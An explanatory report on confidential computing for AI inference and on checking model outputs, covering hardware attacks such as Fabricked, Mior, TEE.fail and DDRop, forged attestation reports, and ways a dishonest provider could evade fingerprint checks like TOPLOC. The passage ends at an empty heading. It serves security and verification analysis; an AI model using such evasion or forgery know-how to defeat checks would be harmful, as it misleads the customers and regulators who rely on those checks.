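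Cloud companies divide a large server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor creates them and assigns memory to each one. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read all of that memory.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a virtual machine from its hypervisor. Both are features of server processors that cloud companies already rent out. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and restricts which software can access it.

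*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how AMD does this. Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory has about 268 million pages. The Reverse Map Table records who owns each page and what they may do with it. Whenever anything accesses main memory, a hardware unit checks this table and blocks forbidden access. When the server starts, a small processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor, fills in the table. This processor is the root of trust for SEV-SNP and runs firmware that only AMD controls.

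Intel's TDX relies on page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. Trusted Intel firmware manages these tables for each protected virtual machine and keeps them encrypted, so the hypervisor can't redirect a protected address to different memory.

A large language model usually also needs a GPU, but the CPU's protection blocks outside devices, including the GPU, from the virtual machine's memory. Software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the data and places it in unprotected memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The model's answers return the same way. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-IO are designed to give a trusted device direct access to the virtual machine's memory, but *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that NVIDIA does not yet support them on its confidential GPUs.

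Outsiders know less about the GPU's side of this arrangement. Because NVIDIA's system is proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They tested whether data stays protected on the paths between CPU and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

### What the protection costs

Trusted execution slows a model only modestly when it answers questions. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that NVIDIA's H100 GPUs processed 4% to 8% less text per second in confidential mode, and that the slowdown shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

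*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one server with the protection on and off. On the newer B200 with Intel's TDX, the performance penalty was 1% to 3% with tuned software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger penalty to avoidable settings, so a hospital that doesn't tune its software should expect a penalty closer to 30% to 40%. Both work at Confidential.ai, so this was not an independent test.

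Trusted execution does not slow the GPU's arithmetic, but it adds a fixed delay each time the CPU sends the GPU work or data. A 1-millisecond delay would add 5% to a step that takes 20 milliseconds, but only 2% to one that takes 50 milliseconds because it handles more users' questions. Encrypted traffic between GPUs adds a further delay that grows with the amount of traffic, so a model split across several chips may slow down more.

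Trusted execution can also make switching models slower. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an experiment by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which GPUs without this protection swapped models faster. The delay matters little to a hospital that runs one model all day, but it could matter to a cloud service that constantly switches between customers' models.

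### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Calling protected memory "secure" can mean three things. Memory has *confidentiality* if outsiders can't read it, *integrity* if they can't change it without detection, and *freshness* if it always returns the latest value written.

Encryption provides only confidentiality. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common encryption method in which the processor computes a string of bits, called a pad, from a secret key, the memory address and a version number. The processor then flips each data bit where the pad has a 1.

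Suppose a hospital's program stores a dose of 5 milligrams, or 0101 in binary, and the pad is 0011. The memory holds 0110. An attacker who sees 0110 can't work out the dose but can flip the first bit to get 1110. The processor decrypts this to 1101, and the program reads a dose of 13 milligrams.

To detect the change, the processor can store a message authentication code beside the data. It computes this short code from the data and a secret key, so the attacker can't produce the right code for 13 milligrams.

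This still doesn't guarantee freshness. If a doctor lowers the dose from 5 to 2 milligrams, an attacker who saved the old encrypted dose can restore it along with its old code. The code is still valid because the processor made it for that dose, so the program reads 5 milligrams.

Preventing this requires the processor to keep a record of the latest version somewhere the attacker can't reach. One solution is a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers several below it and only the top one has to stay on the chip. An old value would no longer match the top hash. But checking the tree takes extra work. For a terabyte of memory divided into 64-byte blocks, a tree with eight branches at every point needs 12 levels, and the processor may have to fetch and check several of them for a single read.

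Xuan and colleagues note that Intel's SGX, an older system that protects parts of programs, used such a tree, but Scalable SGX, its successor for large servers, does not. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the designs that protect a cloud server's large memory do not guarantee freshness.

SEV-SNP and TDX protect memory integrity largely by controlling access. XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page by security researchers, describes how AMD uses encryption for confidentiality and the Reverse Map Table for integrity. A hypervisor that can't write to a memory page can't change its data or restore an old version. But the processor makes these checks, so they don't stop a device attached to the wires between the processor and the memory.

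| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | encryption and access control | against software | against software |
| Intel TDX, default mode | encryption and access control | against software | against software |
| Intel TDX, cryptographic integrity mode | encryption and access control | against software and some physical changes | against software |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | claimed | claimed | not on NVIDIA's list of protections |

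The table lists what the designs are supposed to achieve, but even as designed, their confidentiality protection has gaps. A program's use of shared parts of the processor can reveal something about its data. Google left such leaks out of its security review of TDX 1.5. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host could use them to infer sensitive data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that software inside the protected environment can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance. The hospital therefore depends on its software supplier to have followed that guidance.

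### Attacks through software

AMD's access control works only if the security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table correctly. Fabricked, an attack developed by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich, prevents this without physical access to the server. It requires control of the hypervisor and of the firmware that starts the motherboard. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is meant to withstand such an attack.

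The malicious firmware changes how the chip routes memory traffic, so some of the security processor's entries never reach the table. Start-up still finishes as if nothing were wrong. The hypervisor can then read and change the protected memory. It can also forge attestation reports, so a hospital that asks for evidence may get a validly signed report about the wrong program. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports the researchers' claim that the attack succeeds every time.

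AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a possible loss of integrity. The researchers say the flaw also breaks confidentiality, and their case is stronger because they could switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory.

AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, about four months before it disclosed the flaw. AMD lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation report should show, so a hospital can refuse to use a server without the fix.

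Researchers soon bypassed the same table again. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack that an ETH Zurich team, including some of the Fabricked researchers, published in November. Like Fabricked, Mior interferes with the table during start-up, but it exploits a different flaw and also needs a device such as a graphics card in the server. The team read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. It also copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, so the machine's reports described the harmless program. The team tested only one processor but thinks two older generations may be vulnerable.

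AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, after the attack was public. Server makers then have to issue their own updates, so a hospital could wait some time for them.

Other attacks break only one guarantee at first. Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google also published in November, reads protected data without changing it. In a test, it recovered the key to an encrypted disk. StackWarp breaks integrity first. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), it lets a malicious host shift a pointer that a running program uses to keep track of its work. The host can make the program run different code without reading its memory. It can then obtain secrets too, so a loss of integrity can lead to a loss of confidentiality.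 AMD released updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025, before CISPA's researchers disclosed it in January 2026.

The attacks on start-up and on the stack pointer all concern AMD, but this is weak evidence that Intel's protection is better. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent of the check they defeated but found it infeasible because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, so nobody outside Intel can say how many similar flaws it contains. AMD had published documentation and reference code that made their work possible. This greater transparency helped researchers find flaws in AMD's design, which AMD could then repair.

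### Attacks that need a visit to the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker places a circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module to record the encrypted traffic. The interposer costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The attack works because encrypting the same value at the same address always gives the same result. An observer can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings. If a location holds only "yes" or "no", the dictionary needs just two entries. In a thesis on these systems, Wilke also criticises encryption that is deterministic in this way and does not protect integrity or freshness.

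TEE.fail breaks confidentiality and also undermines attestation, because the secrets it can recover include the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a computer that has no protection. The researchers used stolen keys to run GPU work outside a protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need to break the GPU's own protection, because the customer relies on the CPU's report to know which software examined the GPU.

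DDRop, which followed in September 2026, attacks freshness. Its interposer makes the memory discard selected writes without alerting the processor. In the earlier example, the doctor's change to 2 milligrams would be lost and the program would go on reading 5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one short visit to install the interposer. Earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

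On Intel's TDX, losing freshness was enough to undermine the other guarantees. The discarded writes left old data in the page tables that control access to memory, which let the researchers read and change another virtual machine's memory in the default mode. The optional cryptographic integrity mode limits this, but they could still give their own malicious virtual machine the measurement of an approved one, and it passed attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

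The manufacturers have responded very differently to these attacks than to Fabricked. AMD announced no fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix it.

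### Whether physical access should count

The manufacturers have reasons for excluding physical attacks. No product can withstand every attack, and someone with a laboratory and plenty of time can do much worse to a computer than attach a circuit board. Locks and cameras may also be a cheaper defence than a hash tree that slows down every customer's work. Intel described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, long before TEE.fail, so it did not invent the exclusion to avoid fixing that flaw.

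But customers buy this protection largely because they don't want to trust the cloud company, which has physical access to the server at all times. NVIDIA's design for confidential AI servers explicitly treats the cloud provider as untrusted, and a hospital might reasonably take this to include the provider's technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest staff, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways an attacker could get access. All of these seem plausible, given that the attack device costs less than a pair of running shoes.

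Excluding physical attacks from the threat model isn't entirely consistent either. Access control already keeps other software out, so memory encryption is largely meant to protect against someone who can get at the memory chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also explains that the company has issued fixes for one physical attack despite placing it outside the threat model. AMD evidently thinks some physical attacks are worth stopping when a fix is available.

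DDRop is a physical attack that mostly doesn't scale, because the attacker has to visit every server. TEE.fail is also physical but scales better, because an attacker who extracts a signing key from a server in their own lab can use it to impersonate protected machines elsewhere until the manufacturer revokes the key.

For a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, the exclusion is tolerable in most cases. The company would lose customers if a technician planted an interposer, so it has good reason to guard its servers. Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. A hospital with a careful provider can combine these certificates with the signed report.

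The advice is much less useful when the data center's owner is the suspect. Suppose a government wants to confirm that an AI company runs only an approved model. The company owns the building, employs the guards and can spend as long as it likes with the servers. A certificate showing that a server is in the company's own data center doesn't reassure the government, because the company could attach an interposer there.

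Excluding physical access in this case excludes the most important attacker, the company itself. A signed report could still reveal an honest mistake or a change by an employee who has no access to the hardware. To rely on the report against the company, the government would also have to control physical access, for example by sealing the servers, sending inspectors without notice or having an independent organisation house the machines. These measures are expensive and could fail, but without them the government would be relying on the company's honesty about what it wants to check.

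### Wrong answers inside a working environment

A chip can compute wrong results even if nobody breaks the isolation around it. Xuan and colleagues assume that the accelerator in their design is secure and that only the memory and connections outside it are untrusted. Commercial systems rely on a similar assumption about the processor. If a faulty multiplier gives the wrong product, the processor can encrypt it, protect it from changes and return it as the latest value, which satisfies confidentiality, integrity and freshness without correcting the error.

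A hardware Trojan can also get around memory encryption. The circuit that made a model misread stop signs replaced weights inside the accelerator, where memory encryption no longer protected them. A Trojan in the security processor would be worse, because that component also controls access to the memory and signs the attestation reports.

Isolation gives a cloud customer privacy, but it can also make a faulty chip harder to find. ByteDance discovered defective GPUs by checking selected calculations while a model was training. A cloud company can't easily run such checks inside a customer's protected virtual machine, so the customer has to run them or allow the company to.

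Isolation adds protection from changes after the program starts. To alter the program, an administrator would have to find a flaw in the protection, exploit a bug in the approved software or tamper with the hardware. A start-up report therefore stays useful for much longer. Isolation also narrows the search for the cause when an answer looks wrong, because the hospital can check the approved software, its input and the chip first.

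How much isolation helps the hospital depends on what was likely to go wrong. Suppose the chance that someone uses the host software to corrupt a diagnosis in a given year is 10 in 10,000, and the chance that a bad chip does so is 1 in 10,000. If isolation stops nine out of ten attacks through the host, the combined risk falls from about 11 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. Even perfect isolation would reduce it only to 1 in 10,000, because the risk from the chip would remain.

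## Checking the result instead of the machine

A hospital can rent a server with perfect isolation and a valid attestation report and still get a wrong answer from a faulty multiplier. It could detect the error by checking the answer instead of the machine. A good check would catch errors caused by a worn circuit, a hardware Trojan or a compiler bug, because each does harm here only by changing the result.

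Checking results is the strongest challenge to the claim that nobody can trust an AI system without transparent hardware. If people can check results, they need to know very little about the chips that produced them. Only the weakest of the claim's three readings then holds, which is that trust requires evidence that the result is right. Here, a result is "right" if it follows from the model's weights and the input, whether or not the diagnosis is medically correct.

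### Running the calculation again

The simplest check is to run the model twice and compare the answers, which doubles the computation. If the answers differ, the hospital knows that something went wrong but not which answer to trust. A third run settles this by majority vote. Some processors for cars and aircraft use the same principle.

Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, independent of the others. Two runs then both go wrong about once in a million cases, and even then the hospital notices unless they go wrong in the same way. It needs a third run only when the first two disagree, about once in 500 cases, so it averages barely more than two runs per case.

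Checking a language model's answer takes less computing time than that. A model generates text slowly because each token depends on the ones before it, but a checker who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times, so the second run should take roughly a fifth to a third as long as the first. A hospital could reduce the time further by checking only some of the answers, as ByteDance does with selected calculations during training. Checking a sample works well for finding a GPU with a lasting defect, but it can easily miss an error that happens once.

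Repeating a computation on a second chip doesn't reveal a flaw that both chips share. Intel's original Pentium processor had missing entries in a table it used for division, so it computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Two of these processors would have given the same wrong answer. Two accelerators would also give matching wrong answers if a foundry had built the same Trojan into both.

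The hospital could check the result on a second chip from another manufacturer, which probably doesn't share the flaw. But chips from different manufacturers round differently, so the hospital could only check that the results roughly match. An exact comparison seems to require a chip of the same make, which may have the same flaw.

### Why honest machines disagree

A model can give many answers to the same question even when it runs on only one make of chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the company Thinking Machines, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, always taking the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight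 gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines traced the differences between repeated runs of a model to changing batch size. It found that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish their work, which people often blame, is rarely the cause. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

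In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) looked for everything else that changes the result. He found that different cards of the same GPU model gave results identical to the last bit, even when he rented them from different companies. The number of other questions in the batch often changed the result, but their wording never did. A major update of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. He found true randomness only in some routines for models with weights compressed to integers, where the order of addition does depend on which core finishes first.

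In some systems, the wording of other questions processed in the same batch can affect a model's output. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports measurements on models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size moved those numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. With a form of 8-bit arithmetic that sets one common scale for the whole batch, they moved by up to 0.03, depending on the other texts in it.

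These differences between honest runs are mostly harmless to the user, but they let a company that secretly uses a cheaper model blame rounding when its answers don't match.

### What exact agreement costs

Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The slowdown of about 20% that later papers often quote is for matrix multiplication alone.

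Sharing a server can worsen the slowdown caused by making answers reproducible. *LLM-42* describes a test in which only one of eleven requests needed a reproducible answer. The software put the whole batch through the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%.

Newer systems seem to add much less overhead. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time rises by only about 1.8%, though this is its developers' own figure. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that controls the size and shape of each batch so that the ordinary fast routines always add numbers in the same order. The system processed 15% to 324% more text than software whose results don't depend on batch size. DeepSeek has built routines of this second kind into its V4 model and, according to Cankaya, claims they add little overhead.

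A "deterministic" setting doesn't always produce identical outputs. *Vosti* (2026) reports tests of the deterministic modes in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. The tests varied the batch size, the way the server divided long prompts and whether it reused earlier work, and both programs still produced mismatches. A hospital that relied on exact comparison with this software could get false alarms about machines that were working properly.

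Cankaya's alternative keeps the fast software unchanged. The provider records which GPU model, weights and software versions it used, how it split the model across chips, and the batch size at every step. Someone with this record can reproduce the calculation exactly. He also wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA's arithmetic on an ordinary CPU, including the rounding inside the matrix units. In one test on a small Qwen model with a 4,000-token text, the program predicted all 71 million intermediate values to the last bit.

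This lets a CPU from another manufacturer check a GPU exactly, so verifiers largely no longer have to choose between an exact comparison and an independent chip. It can also expose a provider who secretly used different software or a larger batch, because either would usually change the rounding in the last digits. So far, the program imitates only NVIDIA GPUs and doesn't cover training. It also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the type behind most leading systems, although Cankaya expects them to pose no new difficulty.

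Imitating a GPU is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. If a provider has falsified 0.1% of its records, a checker who examines 3,200 of them has about a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server CPUs working continuously for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many for the full imitation. A government could easily afford that to find out whether an AI company is honest about its work. But the check does little for a patient whose answer is the only false one among 3.2 million, because a sample of that size has only a 0.1% chance of including it.

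### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A referee, either a person or a small computer, can also settle a disagreement between two large servers without repeating the whole calculation. Both servers run the model and record a hash of their intermediate results after each step. If the final answers differ, the referee searches for the first step where the hashes differ.

Suppose there are eight steps. The referee asks both servers for their hashes after step 4 and finds that they match, so the disagreement began later. The hashes after step 6 differ, and so do those after step 5, which means the disagreement began in step 5. The referee repeats only that step, starting from the results both servers accepted, and sees which server was right.

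Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so 34 questions are enough to find the first disputed operation among the sixteen billion that an eight-billion-weight model performs to produce one token.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the method needs just one honest server. However, a customer can't use it to verify a result alone. If both servers belong to the same dishonest company, or share the same faulty circuit, they agree and no dispute begins. The method also requires at least two full runs, and the servers must get exactly the same result on every step that both perform correctly. Otherwise, rounding differences will keep causing disputes.

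### Fingerprints of an honest run

When exact agreement is impractical, a checker can test whether the difference between two runs falls within a set threshold. The checker doesn't need to know the provider's batch sizes, but the evidence is statistical.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker runs the finished text through the same model, recomputes those values and compares them with the fingerprint. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

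In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and software versions produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. When the provider secretly told the model to praise tacos in every answer, there were at least 67 mismatches, and when it used a different model, there were at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no missed cases. They chose the thresholds after studying error figures from the same experiments, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that a slightly different threshold would also have worked.

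They acknowledge that small changes, such as a minor edit to the instructions or slight additional training, are harder to detect. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers is also difficult to tell apart from 16-bit arithmetic. A dishonest provider can get round the check more simply by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the large one over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. As Karvonen and colleagues put it, the fingerprint shows that the text and the internal values fit together, but not that the model wrote the text.

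Token-DiFR also checks the choice of tokens. Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the checker share the seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the experiments they did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token fell short of its own choice. A small gap is probably due to rounding, but a large one suggests that something went wrong. The check could therefore reveal a fault like the one that made Claude drop its most probable token in 2025, provided that the checker's own software didn't have the same fault.

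Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the method separates honest batches of text from altered ones, using only thresholds that falsely flagged at most 1% of honest batches. It detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits. With one Qwen model running on a mixture of GPU types, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, or a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. A version that gave more weight to rare large gaps did much better.

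A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and the provider had to send 25% to 75% less data than with TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the provider chose the words.

When faults are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If a hospital tests 1,000 batches and one is bad, it should expect about ten false alarms along with the real one, and someone has to rerun all eleven or so. The tests also need enough text to average out the rounding, so they are much better at detecting that a provider has used the wrong model all month than at confirming that one short answer is right.

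### Checking a product with a random vector

All these methods repeat the model's work in some way. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, and in the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication with far less computation than doing it again.

Suppose a server multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the server returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies that by A, and compares the result with Cr. If C is the product of A and B, the two must be equal.

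| Vector r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column, where the error is, by zero. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) find it. A random vector of zeros and ones misses a wrong product at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. With 20 independent random vectors, the chance that all of them miss it is at most one in a million.

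Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications, or 3/n as many. For n = 4,096, one check takes about 1/1365 as many multiplications as the full product, and twenty checks take about 1.5% as many.

The server must not be able to predict r. If it could predict that the checker would use (1, 0), it could return any values in the second column and still pass the check. A checker with a sabotaged random number generator would therefore be nearly useless, even if the rest of its hardware worked.

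How much computation the check saves also depends on how much work the server does at once. When a chatbot writes one token for one user, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single column of numbers, and checking that multiplication in the same way takes as much computation as doing it. If the checker waits for a 2,000-token answer and checks all the columns together, checking the multiplications for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes about a thousandth of the computation the server used to do them.

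Rounding affects this check too. The two sides must match exactly with whole numbers, but in bfloat16 rounding can make them differ slightly even if the server made no mistake. The checker therefore has to allow a margin, and it misses errors smaller than that margin. It also needs the results of every multiplication inside the model. For a 4,096-token text on a model with 70 billion weights, the final layer's results alone take up about 67 megabytes, based on Ong and colleagues' figures.

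### Proofs that a model ran correctly

Freivalds' check leaves out the steps between the multiplications and requires the checker to know the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole calculation while the weights stay secret. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust the GPU.

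Most systems that handle large models use a procedure called sumcheck, which relies on random questions much as Freivalds' method does. Suppose a server claims that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. These are the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The server adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
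2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, which gives 23. The server sends f(5, y), which is 11 + y. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 23.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, which gives 14. It then uses the commitment to confirm that f(5, 3) really is 14.

If the server had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step, such as 3 + 5x. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x from a huge range almost certainly leaves the server with another false claim, which the last step exposes. Checking the sum of four numbers takes two rounds, and checking the sum of a billion takes only 30. For functions that aren't simple sums, such as exponentials, the server proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

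The same reasoning applies to accidental errors. If a faulty multiplier gives the wrong product, the provider's numbers become inconsistent and the proof fails. A customer who has a valid proof of a single result therefore doesn't need information about the machine that computed it.

The drawback is the cost of making the proof. Xia and colleagues at Shenzhen University measured six proof systems and the seven basic operations that these systems spend their time on. Some of the results, which they published in November 2026, are:

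| What the system proved | Tokens | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer of a 7-billion-weight model (zkLLM) | 1,024 | 34 seconds | under a millisecond |
| the same layer | 2,048 | 48 seconds | under a millisecond |
| a whole 270-million-weight model (DeepProve) | 64 | 4.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| the same model | 1,024 | 21 minutes | 5 seconds |
| one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model (VeriLoRA) | 2,048 | 4.2 minutes | 40 seconds |
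| one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-weight model (VeriLoRA) | 2,048 | 5.5 minutes | 47 seconds |

The 48 seconds cover one of 32 layers, so Xia and colleagues estimate that a proof for the full model would take about 25 minutes. Proving a layer took roughly 250 to 340 times as long as running it, and proving a fine-tuning step of the smaller model took up to 11,000 times as long. The larger fine-tuning step didn't fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. A hospital could wait 25 minutes for proof of a routine scan, but not in an emergency.

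Older estimates are much worse. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer and 18 more to check it. They assumed a separate proof for every token and took 803 seconds as the time to check each proof, but Xia and colleagues report 803 seconds as the time to produce a proof for a pass over 2,048 tokens. Newer systems also prove a whole answer at once. The company Attestable claims on its blog to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on a single GPU, but nobody has peer-reviewed the claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes even the more practical systems as early-stage infrastructure.

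Chips that speed up one operation may help less than their makers suggest, because the slowest step differs between systems and the steps' running times grow at different rates. In zkLLM, proving facts about the committed data took 36% of the time with 1,024 tokens and 26% with 2,048, while the share spent recomputing the model's intermediate values rose to 44%. A chip that did the 26% part instantly would speed up the whole proof by only about a third. *NanoZK* (2026) describes another option, a system that proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work. It checks all the proofs for a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds.

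A proof also covers only what its designers wrote into it. While testing changes to zkLLM's public code, Xia and colleagues found that their version didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so someone could alter the weights and the proof would still pass. The flaw was in the code, not the mathematics, but a customer who sees only "proof valid" can't tell the difference. The proofs they measured also describe a version of the model that uses whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic. If the hospital's GPU runs the usual floating-point version, the proof covers a slightly different calculation.

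### What the checker still has to trust

Every check runs on some machine, and the proofs offer no protection if a Trojan in the hospital's computer makes it display "valid" for all of them. But the checking machine can be much smaller and simpler than the one it checks. A phone could check a proof that took a data center minutes to produce, and a doubtful customer could repeat the check on three phones from different makers. Huang's inspectable device is too slow to run a large language model, but using it to check one is quite realistic. Token-DiFR and TOPLOC are less helpful here because their checker has to run the full model, which usually requires its own accelerator.

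Neither a proof that a model ran correctly nor a commitment to its weights shows that the model is any good. The network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals would get a valid proof for every judgement. Xia and colleagues cite an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to a much smaller one. The proof still passes, although the customer is paying for a large model and getting the work of a small one. To detect this, somebody has to test the committed model on real questions.

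Checking results also doesn't keep data secret. A server can return a correct diagnosis with a valid proof and still send a copy of the patient's record to someone else. Zero-knowledge proofs that hide the provider's weights from the customer still leave the customer's question visible to the provider. Running the model twice exposes the record to a second machine, and a referee may need to see part of it too. Researchers are working on ways to compute with encrypted data, but Xia and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with its own drawbacks. Until such methods are practical for large models, a hospital that sends patient records to a rented server needs evidence about the hardware and the people who run it, even if the hospital can check every answer.

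## What everyday users can verify

A user who asks her phone's assistant when her mother's flight lands can check the arrival time with the airline, but she has no similar way to find out who else read the email where the assistant found the flight number. For ordinary users, evidence about hardware is therefore mostly about privacy, and the phone or someone else has to gather nearly all of it.

When an AI model processes a user's email, what she needs to know depends on where the model runs. If it runs on her phone's accelerator, she needs to know whether other apps can access her data. If it runs in a data center, she needs to know whether anyone there can read her email and whether outsiders have examined the version of the software running on the server.

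### What the phone shows its owner

Apple's assistant handles simple requests on the phone and sends harder ones to Apple's Private Cloud Compute service. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* explains that iPhone owners can export a list of the requests their phones sent there. Apple now also runs some features on Google's servers, and in July 2026 it introduced a pop-up that asks for consent before the phone sends data to those servers, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

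The phone's own software produces both the list and the pop-up, and neither shows what the server does with the data. A developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, what evidence users can get about where a given request was processed. The pop-up names Google Cloud, which is part of the answer, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed which of Google's regions are involved.

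### How a public log exposes a secret change

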